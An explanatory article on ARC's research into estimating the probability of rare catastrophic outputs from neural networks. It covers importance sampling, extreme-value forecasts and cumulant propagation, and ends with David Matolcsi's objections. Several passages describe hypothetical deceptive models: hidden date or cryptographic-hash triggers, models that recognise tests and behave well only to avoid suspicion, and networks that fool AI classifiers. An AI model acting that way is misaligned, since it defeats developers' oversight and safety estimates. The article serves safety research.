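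In ARC's example, the researchers know that the conditions are independent because they understand the network, the detector and the inputs. Engineers can argue that two pumps fail independently by pointing to their separate rooms and power supplies. But a network's conditions all depend on the same activations, so researchers would have to derive independence from the weights. ARC wants an algorithm to do this, rather than a person reading the weights. The algorithm would use a formal explanation of the network, which could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand.

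### Searching for triggers or extrapolating from activations

ARC calls the general problem of finding the probability of an output too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples "low-probability estimation". In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried it on small transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they picked a token and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next one.

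The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce a given one of these tokens even once.

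One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution Q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

P(failure) = average of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x), for inputs x drawn from Q.

Suppose a failure requires one particular token out of 1,000 in each of three positions, so its probability is 10⁻⁹. If sampling from Q gives the right token half the time in each position, one sample in eight is a failure. Each failure gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁹. A few hundred samples are enough if the researcher has found the right tokens. Wu and Hilton found promising tokens by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the target's score.

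The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and estimates how often the activations would move far enough to produce the target. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A better version splits each set of final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This can yield 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 samples, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, although uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

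Importance sampling performed best, followed by the method that recombined activations. Both did better than the bell-curve method and ordinary sampling. This counts against ARC's approach so far, because searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internals.

However, importance sampling works only if the search succeeds. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in its newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. A cryptographic trigger would be even harder to find. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a number, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an input that gives a chosen number. A network that misbehaved only when the hash of its input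 began with a long string of zeros could defeat any practical search.

Someone who understood the network's internals might still see the branch that leads to the bad behaviour. The 2024 extrapolation method would miss this branch because it uses only the last layer's activations on ordinary inputs. Hilton said ARC hoped to develop methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

### Extreme-value forecasts

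Another method estimates rare behaviour from the model's outputs alone. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that a model would give a particular harmful response to each query in a test set, then studied how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of queries grew. Extreme-value theory describes the shape that the upper end of many distributions follows. By fitting that shape to the highest probabilities in their test set, Jones and colleagues could forecast the highest probability in sets up to about 1,000 times larger.

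As a simplified example, suppose a developer gives each query a danger score. In a test of several thousand queries, 10% score above 2, 1% above 4 and 0.1% above 6. The share falls tenfold with every two extra points, so the developer predicts that one query in a million will score above 12.

The forecast is reasonable if the same process produces both the ordinary high scores and the rare ones. But suppose one query in a million contains a hidden trigger that raises the score to 20. A test of 5,000 queries has a 99.5% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the fitted line would estimate the probability of a score that high at one in ten billion. The developer's sample would lack the trigger, just as the engineer's sample of metal brackets lacked the casting flaw.

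Extreme-value forecasts are still the more practical tool because they work on commercial language models. ARC's newer methods don't work on those models yet, but they don't rely on the assumption that the unseen tail resembles the part already sampled.

### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cumulant propagation. The method starts with a statistical description of all the inputs and calculates what that description becomes after each layer, without running any inputs through the network. This gives a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs behave like tested ones.

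The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and dependence among three quantities. Cumulants of third order and higher are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they show how far a distribution departs from one.

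The networks are MLPs with ReLU units and no attention layers. The inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so their averages μ are all zero, each has a variance of 1 and their covariances are zero. Multiplying by a layer's weights W changes the averages and the table of covariances Σ exactly as follows:

μ → Wμ and Σ → WΣWᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

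The ReLUs are harder to handle. The simplest useful version of the method treats the total entering each unit as normally distributed and uses a formula to calculate the mean and variance of the unit's output. For a total with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. To get the covariance between two units' outputs, the method multiplies the covariance of their incoming totals by each unit's probability of being on. It repeats these steps for each layer and then reports the mean of the network's final output.

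The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows where this works and where it fails. With standard normal inputs, each difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the average is 0.564 for each ReLU and 1.128 for y, which is exact apart from rounding.

Although the program's average is exact, its estimates of rare values can be badly wrong. One reason is the covariance, which it calculates as −2 × ½ × ½ = −0.5 when the true value is −0.318. It therefore puts the variance of y at 0.36 instead of 0.73. If a later unit switches on when y exceeds 4, the program would estimate that this happens for one input in a million, but it actually happens for about one in 210. The other reason is that the distribution of y is lopsided, so a bell curve would give one in 2,600 even with the correct variance.

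This network is an unusually bad case because its two units depend on each other completely. In a wide network with random weights, each total is the sum of many weakly related contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. Two units in a layer of width n typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or 1/16 when the width is 256. At that width, the program's shortcut misses only about 2% of the covariance between two typical outputs.

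The program can reduce the remaining error by keeping higher-order cumulants. If it keeps them up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. The computation also grows quickly with K, since a layer of 256 units has 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that reduces the computation by roughly a factor of n. For smooth polynomial units in place of ReLUs, they proved that at a fixed depth and a sufficiently large width, the method reaches a small target error with about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs.

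### Accuracy on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks and used 17 billion samples to find the true averages. On networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, their best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times less than with sampling.

They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLUs in the four-layer networks with units that output 1 when their total input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Third-order cumulant propagation needed about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or around two in a million.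 Sampling would need about 6 million runs to be that accurate.

Wu and colleagues also measured the average, variance and third cumulant of the final totals by sampling, then used the same formula to estimate the probability of exceeding 3. This did better than fitting a bell curve, so including the third cumulant helped, but worse than calculating the cumulants from the weights, so that calculation helped too.

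At probabilities around two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit, the advantage disappeared and no method did much better than guessing zero. Those probabilities are still well above aviation's limit of one in a billion, and the test event was much simpler than a catastrophe.

The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. At eight hidden layers, the version with fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the fourth-order error by 16, while the sampling error hardly changes. A wider network would restore the method's advantage over sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs compare less well on running time.

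The most important restriction is that the accuracy results hold only for random weights and normally distributed inputs. Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a tiny network to imitate a random one, reducing the estimated error at each step. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

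### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition site AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on these methods. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average output within a limit on computation. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's fourth-order version had failed. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC planned at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

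The next round, Phase 1, used 32 layers. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (2026), by an entrant with the username skibidi toilet, describes a different way to estimate the average. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output, so a formula can account for the input's length. The program then only has to average over directions, which it does by cubature, combining the function's values at carefully chosen points.

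The program is closer to efficient testing than to a mechanistic estimate, because it runs the network on chosen inputs and infers the average from them. The contest's compute limit allows about 65,000 runs. If entries like this one win, ARC's expectation will have been wrong for deep networks of moderate width, at least for now. "Provably near-optimal" is the entrant's own description, and ARC's list of posts includes one launching the challenge but none reporting results.

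Even a clear win for mechanistic methods would not solve the harder problem of estimation for trained networks. AIcrowd calls such estimation the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's work on random networks is part of a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. In plain words, it states that for every kind of network there is a mechanistic method that estimates average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does for about the same computation, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. In symbols, the accuracy condition is

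E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

M_θ is the network with weights θ, G is the estimator, and π is the explanation, which may be about as long as the list of weights. E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over random inputs x. The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs, and G may use about as much computation as those runs. The context c is a part of the input chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. Without c, the explanation could contain the answer.

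ARC gives an example of how an explanation helps. A program takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and its average output is 0.49 instead of the 0.5 a simple calculation gives. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the estimator has to match sampling with a million runs. The variance of a single run is about 10⁻⁹, so the principle allows a typical error of 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is 30 times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. The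 rare-event results show that such gains are possible for random networks, but nobody has shown them for large trained ones.

The principle also depends on what "mechanistic" means, which ARC hasn't formally defined. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the usual working definition is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a program's average output is 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would include the 100 known outputs but still predict an average of 0 for the remaining inputs.

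That is a sensible precaution with a network that may recognise tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. By the same rule, ARC's example of three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because it uses sampling to measure how often each condition holds. Fault trees also use sampled failure rates for parts such as pumps, but a pump doesn't behave better because someone is testing it.

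### Watching the network train

Random weights are easier to analyse because training hasn't selected them to work together. Training can create pairs of units as dependent as the two in y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), or a mechanism that responds only to an exact combination of many activations. In either case, dropping the high-order cumulants could remove the information that matters. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random remainder, but this still requires finding the structured part.

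Analysing a network's finished weights may not be enough to find its structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's workings could be hidden this well in its weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

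The version of the principle designed for this runs an explaining algorithm alongside training, which takes about as long as the training itself. ARC considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The argument from cryptography shows only that hidden structure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. But if the algorithm has to observe training, neither an outside assessor who receives only the final weights nor a developer checking an existing model could make a reliable estimate.

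ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. The ARC researcher wrote that the team didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the general task, finding structure and using it in an estimate. He thought good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Real inputs and a definition of catastrophe

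The random-network experiments used inputs from a known formula, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Researchers can only measure how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships. ARC therefore accepts sampling for the inputs. It rejects sampling for the network on the grounds that training has shaped the weights to look good to developers, and may have shaped them to deceive, while nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose.

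This is reasonable for most users but not for attackers. ARC's plan partly allows for them. A developer would search for the distribution of inputs with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the network to lower that estimate. For this to work, the estimate must stay accurate for every distribution tried in the search, including very unusual ones.

The calculation also needs an exact definition of catastrophe. ARC suggests that a group of AI models could investigate each output at length and classify it, but acknowledges that a smarter network might fool them. The estimate would leave out any harm that these models missed. In 2026, the ARC researcher said that the most neglected part of the programme was the question of what to align a network to.

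### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical that its plans would succeed. ARC recommends his criticisms to readers who want to understand the objections. His main worry, detailed in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (Matolcsi, 2025), is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion. Matolcsi saw no clear way to distinguish the two kinds of brute fact.

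Matolcsi also doubted that an explaining algorithm would search in the right places. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it checked whether the model was deceptive. A catastrophe detector could in principle direct the search towards what matters, but he knew of no workable plan for this.

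In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the programme had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system, and treats only facts about the input data as brute facts. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact of that kind. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple brute facts should look for an explanation of it rather than assume it. The researcher also said that ARC no longer needs to decide which parts of a network deserve an explanation. A single explanation would cover all the structure that training creates, and the estimator would use more computation to handle unstructured details.

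This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but it makes the task more ambitious because the explanation now has to cover the whole network. The researcher acknowledged that deciding which facts about real data to model is still an open problem, and ARC has postponed most of the work on it.

Another ARC researcher said one of his biggest worries was the objection that very small probabilities would be "lost in the noise". An estimate of 10⁻¹² is useless if the method's error is 10⁻⁸. He had hoped to deal with brute facts later, but the discussion persuaded him that no realistic use of the method could avoid them, because developers train any model worth worrying about on real data.

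As Matolcsi understood it, ARC's researchers usually gave their full plan a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was much lower. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he wrote that either the research direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics after more than a year at ARC. The newer plan should at least be easier to test. The returning researcher's example was to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Chess has exact rules and needs no data about people, so the brute facts that worried Matolcsi wouldn't explain a failure on this test.
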